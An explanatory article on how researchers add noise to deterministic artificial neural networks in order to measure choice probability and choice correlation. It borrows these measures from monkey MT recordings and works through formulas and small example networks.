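# Sources of trial-to-trial variability in deterministic artificial neural networks

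## Why repeated trials work in a brain and fail in a fixed network

Trial-to-trial variability is the difference between a system's responses when an experimenter repeats the same experiment on it. Brains vary a great deal. A neuron that fires twelve times while an animal looks at a pattern may fire nineteen times when the animal sees the same pattern a minute later, in part because ion channels in the neuron's membrane open and close at random. The animal's judgement of a faint pattern also changes from one showing to the next. Artificial neural networks are the layered programs behind image classifiers and language models. Training sets their weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each element of a network responds to the elements before it. After training, most networks give the same result every time they receive the same input.

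Neuroscientists use the brain's variability to study decisions. They repeat one stimulus many times, record a neuron, and check whether its chance fluctuations correlate with the animal's choice on the same trial. Researchers who study artificial networks often have a similar question, which is what elements a decision depends on, but this method doesn't work on a network that responds identically every time. They have to add fluctuations first, and different ways of adding them can lead to different conclusions about the same network.

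### The same-trial design

In a same-trial design, researchers record one element of a system along with the system's behaviour and test whether the two vary together from trial to trial. In the standard example, *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996) recorded single neurons in MT, an area of the macaque visual cortex where most neurons respond to movement and fire most for one direction. On each trial, a monkey watched a field of flickering dots for two seconds. A set share of the dots, called the coherence, moved together in one direction, while the rest appeared at random positions. The monkey then reported the direction by looking towards one of two small lights, and received a drop of water or juice if it was correct.

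The experimenters fitted the display to the neuron they were recording that day. The dots filled the part of the visual field to which the neuron responded and moved at its preferred speed, and the two possible answers were the neuron's preferred direction and the opposite, or null, direction. They also kept the motion weak. *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992) explains that at the coherences where monkeys begin to make mistakes (below about 10%), few individual dots travel far enough to reveal the direction, so the animal has to combine many brief local signals. Weak motion is essential because under strong motion the monkey would give the same answer on every repeat, leaving no variation in behaviour to correlate with the neuron's activity.

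The stimulus has to stay fixed within each comparison. Across all trials, a neuron's firing correlates with the monkey's answer simply because motion in the neuron's preferred direction both drives the neuron and leads the monkey to report that direction. This dependence of average activity on the stimulus is called the neuron's tuning. To remove its effect, the experimenters took all the trials at one coherence and one direction, split them by the monkey's answer, and compared the neuron's firing between the two groups.

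### Choice probability

Choice probability (CP) summarises this comparison. It is the probability that the neuron's activity on a random trial ending in choice A exceeds its activity on a random trial ending in choice B, with the same stimulus on both. In the MT experiment, A is the neuron's preferred direction. Britten and colleagues suggest picturing an observer who receives the firing rates from two trials, one ending in each choice, and always guesses that the higher rate came from the preferred-direction choice. The observer will be right with a probability equal to CP. A value of 0.5 means that activity and choice are unrelated, 1 means that they are perfectly related, and values below 0.5 mean that the neuron fires less before a preferred-direction choice.

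Suppose a neuron fires 12, 15, 17, 18 and 21 times on five trials that ended in choice A, and 10, 13, 14, 16 and 18 times on five that ended in choice B. That makes 25 possible pairs with one trial from each pile. The A trial has the higher count in 17 of them, the B trial in 7, and one pair (18 against 18) is a tie. Counting the tie as half a win gives 17.5 out of 25, so CP is 0.70. In symbols, with a and b standing for the activity on random trials of the two kinds:

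CP = P(a > b) + ½ P(a = b)

This number is also the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a graph from signal detection theory. The curve plots the share of A trials at or above a criterion against the share of B trials at or above it, as the criterion drops step by step from above the highest count. For the ten counts above, the area is 0.70. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains this equivalence for radiologists, comparing scans of healthy and diseased patients and scoring each pair 1, ½ or 0 as here. The equivalence holds whatever the shape of the two distributions. Only the rank order of the values matters, so multiplying every count by ten would leave CP at 0.70.

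Real neurons had CPs much closer to chance. Across 299 cells from four monkeys, Britten and colleagues found a mean CP near 0.55, and the cells fired about 7% more on trials when the monkey chose their preferred direction. To test each cell, the experimenters shuffled the pairing of firing rates and choices 2,000 times and checked whether the actual CP fell outside the shuffled range. It did for only about a quarter of the cells, but 84% of those had CPs above 0.5. The effect also appeared at zero coherence, where the dots had no overall direction and neither answer was right.

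An effect this small takes many trials to measure, and five of each choice would be far too few. When the experimenters split each cell's data into odd and even trials and computed CP for each half, the two values often disagreed. They estimated that a reliable measurement requires roughly 100 trials of each choice.

They took the result as a sign that MT neurons contribute to the judgement, and several other findings fit that interpretation. CP remained when every trial used exactly the same dots, so chance differences between displays could not explain it. It fell to about chance, or slightly below, in 33 cells when the dots lay outside the region the neuron responded to. It also shrank in 45 cells when the monkey had to judge motion at right angles to the neuron's preferred axis. The difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the response, which seems early for a signal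 fed back from a finished decision.

Later researchers have been more careful about interpreting a CP above 0.5, because neurons in the same area tend to fluctuate together. A neuron that contributes nothing to the decision can therefore have a CP above 0.5 because its activity is correlated with that of neighbours that do contribute. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, showed in simulations that models based on either correlated noise or selective readout could account for the unusual pattern of CPs they were studying. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, used a general model that allows for feedback from later brain areas as well as feedforward signals. The measure remains in use. *Neuronal and Behavioral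 Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* (2024) found choice-related activity in two earlier visual areas, but it was inconsistent between the two monkeys.

### What a fixed network does on every repeat

The counterpart of the recorded neuron in an artificial network is a unit, which is any element whose activity an experimenter measures. A unit may be a single artificial neuron or a learned feature direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Its activation is a number that represents its activity on a given input. A forward pass is the whole calculation from input to output. Each layer multiplies the activations it receives by its weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function and passes on the results. The last layer produces logits, one raw score for each possible output.

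*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. A customer-service model receives the words "refund order please", and its final layer has two units, with activations 1.0 and 0.5. One possible action is to look up the order. Its weights on the two units are 2.0 and 1.0, so its logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. Another is to escalate the case to a human, with weights 1.0 and 0.5 and a constant of 0.1, so its logit is 1.35. The difference between the two logits, 1.15, can serve as the decision variable, the continuous quantity that determines the choice by falling above or below a threshold (here zero). Because the difference is positive, looking up the order scores higher than escalating.

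This calculation involves no chance. Hydari and Iqbal point out that, with the same weights, input and numerical conditions, a forward pass is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Some training methods do add randomness. The best known, dropout, sets randomly chosen activations to zero on each pass, but standard software turns it off once the model is in use. If the customer-service model runs 200 times on the same input, the two activations will be 1.0 and 0.5 every time.

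CP then depends on how the program turns logits into an action. If it always takes the action with the highest logit, it looks up the order all 200 times, so the other pile is empty and CP is undefined. If it samples the action from the probabilities it computes from the logits, both piles fill. In this example, looking up the order has a probability of 0.637 and escalating 0.202, so 200 runs would yield about 127 trials of the first kind and 40 of the second. Each unit then has about 5,000 pairs to compare. Every pair is a tie and scores ½, so CP is exactly 0.5.

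The value of 0.5 comes from the convention of giving ties half credit. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, compared the area under the ROC curve in several statistical packages and found that most follow this convention, while one Stata command gives ties no credit. On the same small data set, the two rules produced 0.604 and 0.364. With no credit for ties, a unit that never varies would score 0, which a reader used to CP would take for a perfect inverse relation.

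Under either rule, the CP carries no information about the unit's role. In the worked example, the first unit contributes 1.0 to the 1.15 difference between the two actions, the second contributes 0.25, and the constant subtracts 0.1. The first unit therefore matters four times as much to this choice as the second, yet both have a CP of 0.5. A unit with no connection to the output would also have a CP of 0.5. When the CP of an MT neuron dropped to chance, that was a finding about the neuron, because it was still fluctuating but its fluctuations no longer correlated with the choice. A CP of 0.5 can't show this for a constant unit, which has no fluctuations to correlate with the choice.

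Commercial language models do not always behave as this account predicts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. At this setting, the program takes the highest-scoring token (a word or piece of a word) at every step. The model returned 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

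*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) attributes such differences to rounding errors and to low-level routines that do not repeat exactly. Thinking Machines found a more specific cause in the way a server groups requests from many users into batches. The size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding depends on that order. With routines that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The variation therefore comes from the server's traffic. It would be a poor substitute for neural noise because its size depends on other users' requests and it disappears when the experimenter controls the batch.

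### Where variability can come from

An experimenter who wants to run a same-trial design on a fixed network can put variability back in five places.

- The input: add a fresh random disturbance to the image or other stimulus on every trial.
- The activations or weights: disturb the units directly, as *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) does by adding a normally distributed fluctuation to each unit's response, or leave dropout switched on, or draw the weights afresh from a distribution on each pass.
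- The output: leave the forward pass alone and draw the answer at random from the probabilities.
- The wording: put the same question to a language model in different words, as *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) did with two versions of its prompt.
- The training: train the network again from another training seed, the number that fixes its random starting weights and the order of its data, and compare the copies, as *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) does when it reports its correlations seed by seed.

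Vision scientists distinguish external noise, which is random variation in the stimulus, from internal noise, which is random variation that arises inside the system while the stimulus is unchanged. In a simple model from *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (2018), the observer gives one answer if d + e is above zero and the other if it is below. The term d depends only on the stimulus, including its external noise, so it has the same value whenever that stimulus is repeated. The term e is the internal noise and takes a new random value on every trial. An experimenter can therefore detect internal noise by showing the same stimulus twice, because only a change in e can make the answers differ.

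For a fixed network that always chooses the answer with the highest logit, e is zero. Input noise makes its activations vary from trial to trial, but replaying the same noisy input produces the same activations and the same answer. Noise in the activations or weights is internal. Sampling the answer at random is also internal to the system as a whole, though it happens after every unit has taken its value. Rewording the prompt changes the stimulus, so that source of variability is external. Retraining is neither internal nor external, since it replaces the system under study with another one.

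Experimenters can combine the two kinds. *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold* (2023) models cells in the retina with a network that has separate sources of random noise in the stimulus, the first two layers and the output, so the same stimulus can produce different responses.

Where noise enters a brain is an empirical question, and researchers can get the answer wrong. *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* (2015) describes the "sensory noise" hypothesis, which holds that noise in sensory neurons is the main limit on how accurately an animal judges a stimulus. The hypothesis predicts that the animal should discriminate stimuli about as well as an ideal observer who could read those neurons. In an artificial network, there is no noise source to discover because the experimenter chooses where to add noise. If the experimenter adds it to an early layer,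 noise in that layer limits performance because of that choice.

In the customer-service model, a unit's CP depends on where the experimenter adds noise. Suppose the model's two logits are nearly equal for some input, and consider only those two actions. Adding noise to the first unit alone raises its CP above 0.5, while the second unit, which is still constant, stays at 0.5. Adding noise to the second unit alone does the reverse. The weights and each unit's part in the calculation are the same in both experiments. A researcher who saw only one set of results and took CP as a measure of importance would name the right unit or the wrong one depending only on where the noise was added. The experimenter also chooses the amount of noise, so a CP of 0.55 in a network is not comparable to a CP of 0.55 in MT, where the size of the fluctuations was a property of the animal.

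The hypothesis should therefore state where the noise enters and why that place was chosen. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* (2025), a study of how mice decide from a series of cues on their left and right, gives an example from simulation. One of its candidate explanations explicitly attributes errors to noise in the neurons that represent the evidence. The simulated animal misses each cue with a probability of 0.3, a choice justified by earlier analyses of the task that had pointed to sensory noise as the main source of variable behaviour. No such earlier measurement can exist for a fixed network, so the researcher has to justify the choice from the research question, for example by considering which disturbances the network will meet in use or which part of the calculation they suspect carries the decision.

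## How the place where noise enters sets the unit–choice correlation

For a simple kind of network, a short calculation shows exactly how a unit's CP depends on the noise an experimenter adds. The calculation comes from neuroscience, where the standard model of a perceptual decision is that sensory neurons respond to the stimulus, a later stage computes a weighted sum of their responses, and the animal gives one answer if the sum is above a threshold and the other if it is below. Wohrer and Machens (2013) note in *Percept formation from neural populations in sensory decision-making tasks* that early studies could relate this model to CP only through simulations, which assumed particular patterns of correlation between neurons. Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013) then derived the general relationship in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated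 variability*. This relationship also applies to artificial networks because a logit is a weighted sum of activations.

### From noise to choice correlation

Let rᵢ be the activity of unit i on one trial. While the stimulus stays fixed, rᵢ is a constant plus a noise term that averages zero. The decision variable is

d = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + η

Here wᵢ is the readout weight of unit i, which sets how strongly the unit's activity affects d. The last term, η, is output noise, which is added after the units' contributions. Neuroscientists call it decision noise or pooling noise, and sampling the answer token has a similar effect in a language model. The system makes choice A if d is above the threshold.

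The covariance matrix of the units' noise, Σ, has one row and one column per unit. The diagonal entry Σᵢᵢ is the variance of unit i's noise. The off-diagonal entry Σᵢⱼ is the covariance between the noise in units i and j, which is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together and zero if they fluctuate independently.

Choice correlation (CC) is the correlation between rᵢ and d across trials, which means their covariance divided by both standard deviations. Because d is a weighted sum, its covariance with rᵢ is a weighted sum too:

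cov(rᵢ, d) = w₁Σᵢ₁ + w₂Σᵢ₂ + … + wₙΣᵢₙ

In matrix notation, the right-hand side is (Σw)ᵢ. Output noise does not appear in it, since η is independent of the units, but it does add to the variance of d. If s² is the variance of the output noise, then var d = wᵀΣw + s², where wᵀΣw is the variance that comes from the units. The result is

CCᵢ = (Σw)ᵢ / √(Σᵢᵢ · var d)

Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, derive the same ratio for a readout without output noise.

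Only one term in the numerator, wᵢΣᵢᵢ, contains the unit's own weight, which is multiplied by the unit's noise variance. Each of the other terms is another unit's weight multiplied by the noise covariance between the two units. CC therefore depends on Σ as much as on w, and in an artificial network the experimenter's choice of noise fixes Σ.

If every unit's noise is independent, the formula simplifies to CCᵢ = wᵢσᵢ / √(var d), where σᵢ is the standard deviation of unit i's noise. The square of CCᵢ is then the share of the variance in d that comes from unit i, so the squares can't add up to more than 1. This agrees with the intuition Wohrer and Machens describe, that a neuron has a very high CP if the percept depends on it alone and a low CP if it is one of many independent neurons that contribute.

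### From choice correlation to choice probability

Neuroscientists usually report CP because they can see an animal's choice but not its decision variable. In an artificial network, the difference between two logits is available on every run, so a researcher can compute CC directly. To compare the result with CPs from neurons, the researcher needs a conversion. If the noise in rᵢ and d is jointly normal and the two choices are equally frequent, the formula of Haefner and colleagues is

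CPᵢ = ½ + (2/π) · arctan( CCᵢ / √(2 − CCᵢ²) )

Comparing two random trials gives the same formula. Let their activities be a and b and their decision variables be dₐ and d_b. CP is the probability that a − b is positive, given that dₐ is above the threshold and d_b is below it. The trials are independent, so dₐ and d_b are uncorrelated, while a − b has correlation CC/√2 with dₐ and −CC/√2 with d_b. A standard result for three jointly normal variables gives ⅛ + (1/2π)·arcsin(CC/√2) as the probability that all three conditions hold. The two conditions on the decision variables hold together with probability ¼, and dividing by this gives ½ + (2/π)·arcsin(CC/√2), which equals the arctangent formula.

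For small correlations, the curve is close to a straight line:

CPᵢ ≈ ½ + (√2/π) · CCᵢ ≈ 0.5 + 0.45 · CCᵢ

The mean CP of about 0.55 in MT therefore corresponds to a CC of about 0.11. A neuron with that CC shares only about 1% of its variance with the decision variable.

### When one choice is more frequent

Many stimuli lead to one answer more often than the other. Chicharro and colleagues extended the formula to these cases. If p is the proportion of trials that end in choice A, the straight-line version becomes

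CPᵢ ≈ ½ + (√2/π) · h(p) · CCᵢ, with h(p) = √(2π) · φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / (4p(1 − p))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it, and φ is the height of the curve at that point. The factor h is 1 when the choices are equally frequent, 1.04 when 70% of trials end in A, and 1.22 when 90% do. It rises because trials with the rare choice lie far out in one tail of d, which pulls the average values of d for the two choices further apart. The exact version replaces the arctangent with Owen's T function, a standard function for calculating probabilities under two correlated normal variables:

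CPᵢ = ½ + T( Φ⁻¹(p), CCᵢ / √(2 − CCᵢ²) ) / (p(1 − p))

The correction is small. A unit with a CP of 0.55 at equal choice rates would have a CP of about 0.56 at 90%. Sampling error also grows as the choices become uneven, because fewer trials end in the rarer choice. For K trials and a CP near 0.5, Chicharro and colleagues put the standard error at about 1/√(12·K·p(1 − p)). With 30 trials and a 90% choice rate, typical of the stronger motion signals in the MT recordings, the standard error is 0.18, far larger than the effect they were looking for.

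They therefore averaged over cells. Among 74 MT cells with CPs above 0.5, CP rose when one choice dominated, as the formula predicts (p = 0.0006). They found no significant change in 33 cells with CPs below 0.5, but that test had less power, with fewer cells and CPs closer to chance. The rise in the 74 cells was larger than h predicts, and steeper for motion in a cell's preferred direction, so the threshold can't explain all of it. In an artificial network, where each trial is one forward pass, reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes about 3,300 trials when both choices are equally frequent and about 9,300 when one is made 90% of the time.

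### A three-unit example

A network with three units is enough to show the effect of different noise sources. It has two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The units simply copy them: r₁ = x₁, r₂ = x₂ and r₃ = x₁. The readout weights are 1, 0.5 and 0, so the decision variable ignores the third unit:

d = 1 × r₁ + 0.5 × r₂ + 0 × r₃

The first two weights match those in the customer-service model. Without noise, d is exactly at the threshold of 2, so normally distributed noise with a mean of zero sends half of the trials each way.

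Suppose first that the experimenter adds independent noise of variance 1 to each unit. Σ is then the identity matrix, so Σw = w. The variance of d is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. The CCs are 1/√1.25 = 0.89, 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45 and 0, and the CPs are 0.94, 0.70 and 0.50. The table compares this case with three others.

| Noise | var d | CC of units 1, 2, 3 | CP of units 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance 1 on every unit | 1.25 | 0.89, 0.45, 0 | 0.94, 0.70, 0.50 |
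| The same, plus output noise of variance 3.75 | 5 | 0.45, 0.22, 0 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 |
| Independent, but variance 16 on unit 2 | 5 | 0.45, 0.89, 0 | 0.70, 0.94, 0.50 |
| Variance 1 on every unit, correlation of 0.5 between units 1 and 3 | 1.25 | 0.89, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.94, 0.70, 0.70 |

The output noise quadruples the variance of d, which halves every CC without changing the units, their weights or their own noise. Unit 1 now has the CP that unit 2 had before, 0.70, although its weight is still twice unit 2's. The ratio between the CCs stays at two to one, so comparisons between units in the same experiment remain meaningful. However, the absolute size of a unit's CP is weak evidence about that unit.

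Uneven noise is worse because it changes the ranking of the units. When the standard deviation of unit 2's noise rises from 1 to 4, the two units swap CPs, and the one with the smaller weight now appears to matter more. In the last row, unit 3 has no influence on d but has the same CP as unit 2, because its noise is partly correlated with the noise in unit 1, which does influence the decision.

Even in the first row, CP doesn't measure how much each unit contributes to the value of d. Units 1 and 2 contribute equally on average (1 × 1 = 0.5 × 2 = 1), but their CPs differ because equal amounts of noise pass through unequal weights.

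A researcher who knows Σ can undo some of these distortions. With independent noise, dividing each CC by the standard deviation of that unit's noise gives values proportional to the weights. In the uneven case, 0.45/1 and 0.89/4 are again in a ratio of two to one. With correlated noise, recovering the weights requires multiplying the covariances between the units and d by the inverse of Σ. This fails if any unit's noise is an exact linear combination of the noise in others, because Σ then has no inverse. The noise in this example is added after the weights are fixed, and a readout adapted to the noise would have different weights.

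### Why the MT model needed correlated neurons and output noise

Both shared noise and output noise were also needed to explain the recordings from MT. An average MT neuron distinguished the two directions of motion about as well as the monkey did. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome call this a puzzle in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, because an animal that pools many neurons should average out their noise and perform much better than any one of them. They point out that pooling helps less if the neurons share some of their noise.

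Suppose that d is the average response of 100 neurons that prefer one direction minus the average of 100 that prefer the other, and that every neuron has noise of variance 1. If all the noise is independent, the formulas give each neuron a CP of 0.53, and the average of a pool is ten times as precise as a single neuron. With 1,000 neurons in each pool, CP falls to 0.51 and the average is about 32 times as precise. If each pair of neurons within a pool instead has a noise correlation of 0.1, CP is 0.61 with 100 neurons per pool and 0.60 with 1,000, and the average is only about three times as precise as a single neuron with either pool size. Adding neurons beyond the first hundred changes almost nothing in this case, because averaging cannot remove the shared noise.

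Weak correlation therefore explains how neurons in a large pool can have measurable CPs. But in this simple version, the pooled signal is still more accurate than the monkey, and the CPs are somewhat too high. In 1996, members of the group that made the MT recordings used simulations to look for a better match. They drew responses from their recorded data, pooled them, and compared the pools to produce a choice. *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* credits them with the idea of using the animal's accuracy and the neurons' CPs as two separate constraints on one model.

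The model fitted best with pools of at least 100 weakly correlated neurons. The pools had to cover a wider range of sensitivities than the experimenters had recorded, presumably because the brain includes neurons tuned to other directions. The model also needed some noise after the pooling stage. This noise was small compared with a single neuron's but still degraded the pooled signal.

The parameters of such models are hard to estimate from partial recordings. *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration* tests this on a simulated network of 5,000 spiking neurons, in which the decision depended on 80 neurons and on output noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best fit gave 60 neurons and output noise of 0.25. The true values were within the uncertainty of the estimate, but the best fit greatly underestimated the output noise. The method also requires simultaneous recordings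 from at least as many neurons as the decision uses. With fewer, the answer depends on assumptions about the unrecorded neurons. A researcher with full access to an artificial network does not face this difficulty, because they can record every unit in a layer and know how much output noise there is.

### How an unread unit gets a high CP

Gu and colleagues showed the effect of correlated noise in a larger population by simulating 1,000 neurons that respond to heading, the direction in which an animal is moving. Half the neurons preferred leftward headings and half preferred rightward ones. A decoder had to report whether the animal was heading left or right of straight ahead, but it used only 500 of the neurons and gave the other 500 a weight of zero.

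In the simulation, neurons with similar preferences tended to fluctuate together, and neurons with opposite preferences tended to fluctuate in opposite directions. The unread neurons then had clear CPs, which grew as the relation between tuning and noise correlation became steeper. The average correlation over all pairs was close to zero and had little effect on them. This follows from the numerator (Σw)ᵢ. A left–right decision gives rightward neurons positive weights and leftward neurons negative weights, so a fluctuation that raises all of them equally cancels out, while one that raises one group and lowers the other shifts the decision. Any unread neuron that shares in this second kind of fluctuation correlates with the choice.

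Gu and colleagues compared this account with one in which the two groups shared no noise. Without shared noise, the second group's CP differed from 0.5 only if the decoder gave that group some weight. Gu and colleagues then applied both accounts to recordings from MSTd, an area near MT where many neurons respond both to visual motion and to vestibular signals from the balance organs in the inner ear. Some of these neurons, called opposite cells, prefer one heading for visual motion and the reverse heading for vestibular signals. In monkeys, opposite cells tended to have CPs above 0.5 in a vestibular task and below 0.5 in a visual one.

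A model that gave no weight to the opposite cells reproduced this pattern, with average CPs of 0.62 and 0.37. So did a model that gave them some weight but removed the noise they shared with other cells. When Gu and colleagues included both the shared noise and a weight on the opposite cells, the CPs looked much like those of the model that ignored these cells.

The CPs from the two tasks were not enough to choose between the accounts. The model that gave opposite cells some weight fitted the noise correlations measured in 127 pairs of neurons and the spread of CPs when visual and vestibular information were available together. The monkeys' accuracy also supported this model. Their thresholds, the smallest differences in heading they could reliably detect, were 2.1° for visual and 2.0° for vestibular information. The model that ignored opposite cells predicted 1.2° and 2.2°, while the model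 that gave them some weight predicted 2.4° and 2.3°.

A similar check is easier in an artificial network, where researchers can compute a high-CP unit's noise covariance with the other units and see how much of (Σw)ᵢ comes from the unit's own weight.

Units can also share noise through a common gain, a factor that multiplies the activity of many units at once. If the experimenter multiplies all three activations in the example network by the same random factor, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1, and then adds independent noise of variance 1 to each, the CP of the unread unit becomes 0.57, slightly above the average in MT. A gain change has a larger effect on more active units, so it also makes Σ depend on the stimulus. A unit's CP can then differ between stimuli even if the weights stay the same.

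Chicharro and colleagues estimated that gain changes explain 62% of the variability of an average neuron in the MT data. In one cluster of cells, neurons with more gain variability had CPs that changed more steeply with the stimulus (r = 0.58). Their model, which assumed a single gain for the whole population, overestimated the slopes by a factor of more than ten. Shared gain therefore seems a plausible part of the explanation, but gain changes must be less uniform across neurons in the brain than in the model.

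### Where the linear model stops

The formula for CC holds for noise with any distribution, provided that d is a weighted sum. The conversion to CP also requires normal distributions. The conversion can be badly wrong when noise switches a unit between two values, or when the unit's activation function sets negative values to zero. In these cases, a researcher can calculate CP directly by comparing pairs of trials, or report CC alone.

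A more serious limit is that most units in a deep network affect the logits only through further nonlinear layers. If the noise is small enough, d still changes almost linearly with each unit's activity, and wᵢ can stand for the slope of d with respect to unit i. That slope may differ for every input, so this weight describes the network's response to only one stimulus. With larger noise, the linear approximation fails.

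CC can be 0 even for a unit that alone determines the decision. Suppose d = r² and r fluctuates symmetrically around zero. Large positive and large negative values of r both lead to choice A, so r has a CC of 0 and a CP of 0.5. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* extends choice correlations to nonlinear readouts. In this example, correlating r² with d would reveal the relation.

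The linear model also assumes that the units influence the decision but not the reverse. Chicharro and colleagues show that the conversion from CC to CP still holds with feedback, but CC may then differ from the expression based on Σ and w. Within a single forward pass of an artificial network, the choice can't affect the units that produced it, so feedback from the decision can't explain a high CP.

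Finally, a single threshold describes a choice between two options. In a language model, the difference between two logits determines the answer only when every other token is very unlikely. If a third answer is common, the researcher has to drop the trials on which it occurs. This selects trials partly by their noise, which can create correlations between otherwise independent units.

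## Noise added to the input, frozen noise and reverse correlation

The simplest way to make a fixed network's output vary is to change its input slightly on every trial, which leaves the network's own calculation unchanged. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026) did this in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*. They wanted to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people, but on clean photographs from the study's eight categories the networks would have been right at least 98% of the time, so they added noise to the images to make the task harder. They preferred this to adding noise in the deeper layers, which could also have produced mistakes but, in their view, arguably changes the model.

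### The procedure

To test one unit, an experimenter can proceed as follows.

1. Choose an image for which d is close to the threshold, so that small disturbances can change the choice.
2. Draw a random number for each pixel from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and add it to the pixel's value.
3. Run the network and record the unit's activation, the decision variable and the choice.
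4. Return to the clean image, add a fresh noise sample, and repeat several thousand times.
5. Calculate CC from the activations and decision variables, or sort the trials by choice and calculate CP.

In a language model, the experimenter can add noise to the token embeddings instead of to pixels. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token in the first layer's input. A noisy embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real token, so the model is processing an input that doesn't occur in normal use.

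Adding noise to images is complicated by the fact that pixel values must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Klein and colleagues added noise drawn uniformly from between −0.5 and 0.5, then reset any pixel value below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. A mid-grey pixel keeps all of its noise, but a black pixel loses every negative value, which cuts the variance of its noise by more than two-thirds. The noise distribution therefore differs across the image. Using weak noise on a low-contrast image avoids most of this problem.

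### What the correlation measures

For small noise, CC has a simple geometric meaning. The gradient of a quantity is the list of rates at which it changes as each input value rises. Let gᵢ be the gradient of unit i's activation, g_d the gradient of the decision variable, and ε the noise sample. If the noise is small enough for these rates to stay constant, it changes the unit's activation by gᵢ · ε and the decision variable by g_d · ε, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

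When every input value receives independent noise of variance σ², the covariance between rᵢ and d is σ²(gᵢ · g_d). Their standard deviations are σ|gᵢ| and σ|g_d|, where the bars denote the length of a gradient. Dividing gives

CCᵢ = (gᵢ · g_d) / (|gᵢ| |g_d|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if the same small changes to the image drive the unit and the decision, and 0 if the gradients are at right angles. It does not depend on the amount of noise.

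In the three-unit network, r₁ and r₃ both copy x₁, r₂ copies x₂, and d = r₁ + 0.5r₂. The gradient of d with respect to the input is (1, 0.5). The units' gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their CCs are 0.89, 0.45 and 0.89. The third unit has a readout weight of zero, so deleting it would not change any decision, but its CP is 0.94, the same as that of r₁, which has the largest weight. Its CP was 0.50 when independent noise was added to the units.

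More trials would not help, because input noise gives the units the covariances Σᵢⱼ = σ²(gᵢ · gⱼ), which make r₁ and r₃ perfectly correlated. A researcher then can't recover the readout weights from Σ. Real networks rarely contain exact copies of a unit, but training can easily produce many units that respond to similar features, and the decision may depend on only some of them.

Chance alignment is a smaller worry, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.003 of zero. A unit with a CC of 0.11, the value that corresponds to an average MT neuron, therefore almost certainly responds to some of the image features that drive the decision, though the decision may not depend on that unit.

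The result also makes the trials unnecessary when the noise is small, because standard software can calculate both gradients directly. Their cosine is the CC that thousands of noisy trials would estimate. The trials are worth running if the noise is large enough for the gradients to change from one sample to the next.

Adding equal noise to every input is also a choice, and uneven input noise can change the ranking of the units, just as uneven noise on the units did. The gradients also depend on how the network was trained, including whether the training data contained noisy images.

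### Frozen noise

Frozen noise is one random sample that the experimenter stores and presents identically on every repeat. This separates external from internal sources of variability, because any remaining variation must arise inside the system.

Britten and colleagues needed this control because their moving dots were partly random. Two displays with the same coherence and direction differed in the exact placement of the dots. By chance, some displays contained a little more motion in the neuron's preferred direction. This extra motion could have raised CP by both making the neuron fire more and leading the monkey to report that direction.

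They tested this in two ways. In two monkeys, they compared 43 cells recorded with identical dots on every repeat with 108 cells recorded with varying dots. The CPs did not differ significantly (p = 0.55). In a third monkey, they measured another 24 cells under both conditions, randomly mixing the two kinds of trial and using displays with no overall direction of motion. The CPs again did not differ significantly (p = 0.68), and cells with a higher CP under one condition tended to have a higher CP under the other (r = 0.45). A comparison of 24 cells could miss a small contribution from the dots, but the average CP was clearly above 0.5 with identical dots in both experiments.

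In a fixed network, the same control removes the whole effect. Suppose the experimenter freezes a noise sample that adds 0.3 to x₁ and subtracts 0.2 from x₂ in the three-unit network. The activations are then 1.3, 1.8 and 1.3 on every repeat, d is 2.2, and the network always makes choice A. Nothing varies, so CC is undefined. The same happens when the experimenter changes the stimulus in any other way, such as by rewording a prompt, and repeats the changed version exactly.

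Input noise therefore reproduces in a network the kind of covariation that Britten and colleagues took care to exclude. The resulting CC is still useful as a fine-grained comparison of tuning, because it shows whether a unit and a decision are sensitive to the same small changes in a stimulus. But calling it a choice probability suggests that it is comparable to choice probabilities measured in MT, and the frozen-noise control does not support that comparison.

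### Double-pass agreement

Psychologists apply the same idea to a sequence of stimuli. They show a person exactly the same series of noisy images twice and measure the double-pass agreement, which is the share of images that get the same response both times. Neri, in *Intrinsic noise*, points out that an observer without internal noise would behave like a deterministic device and produce two identical series of responses. At threshold, people change their answer to the same stimulus on about one trial in four.

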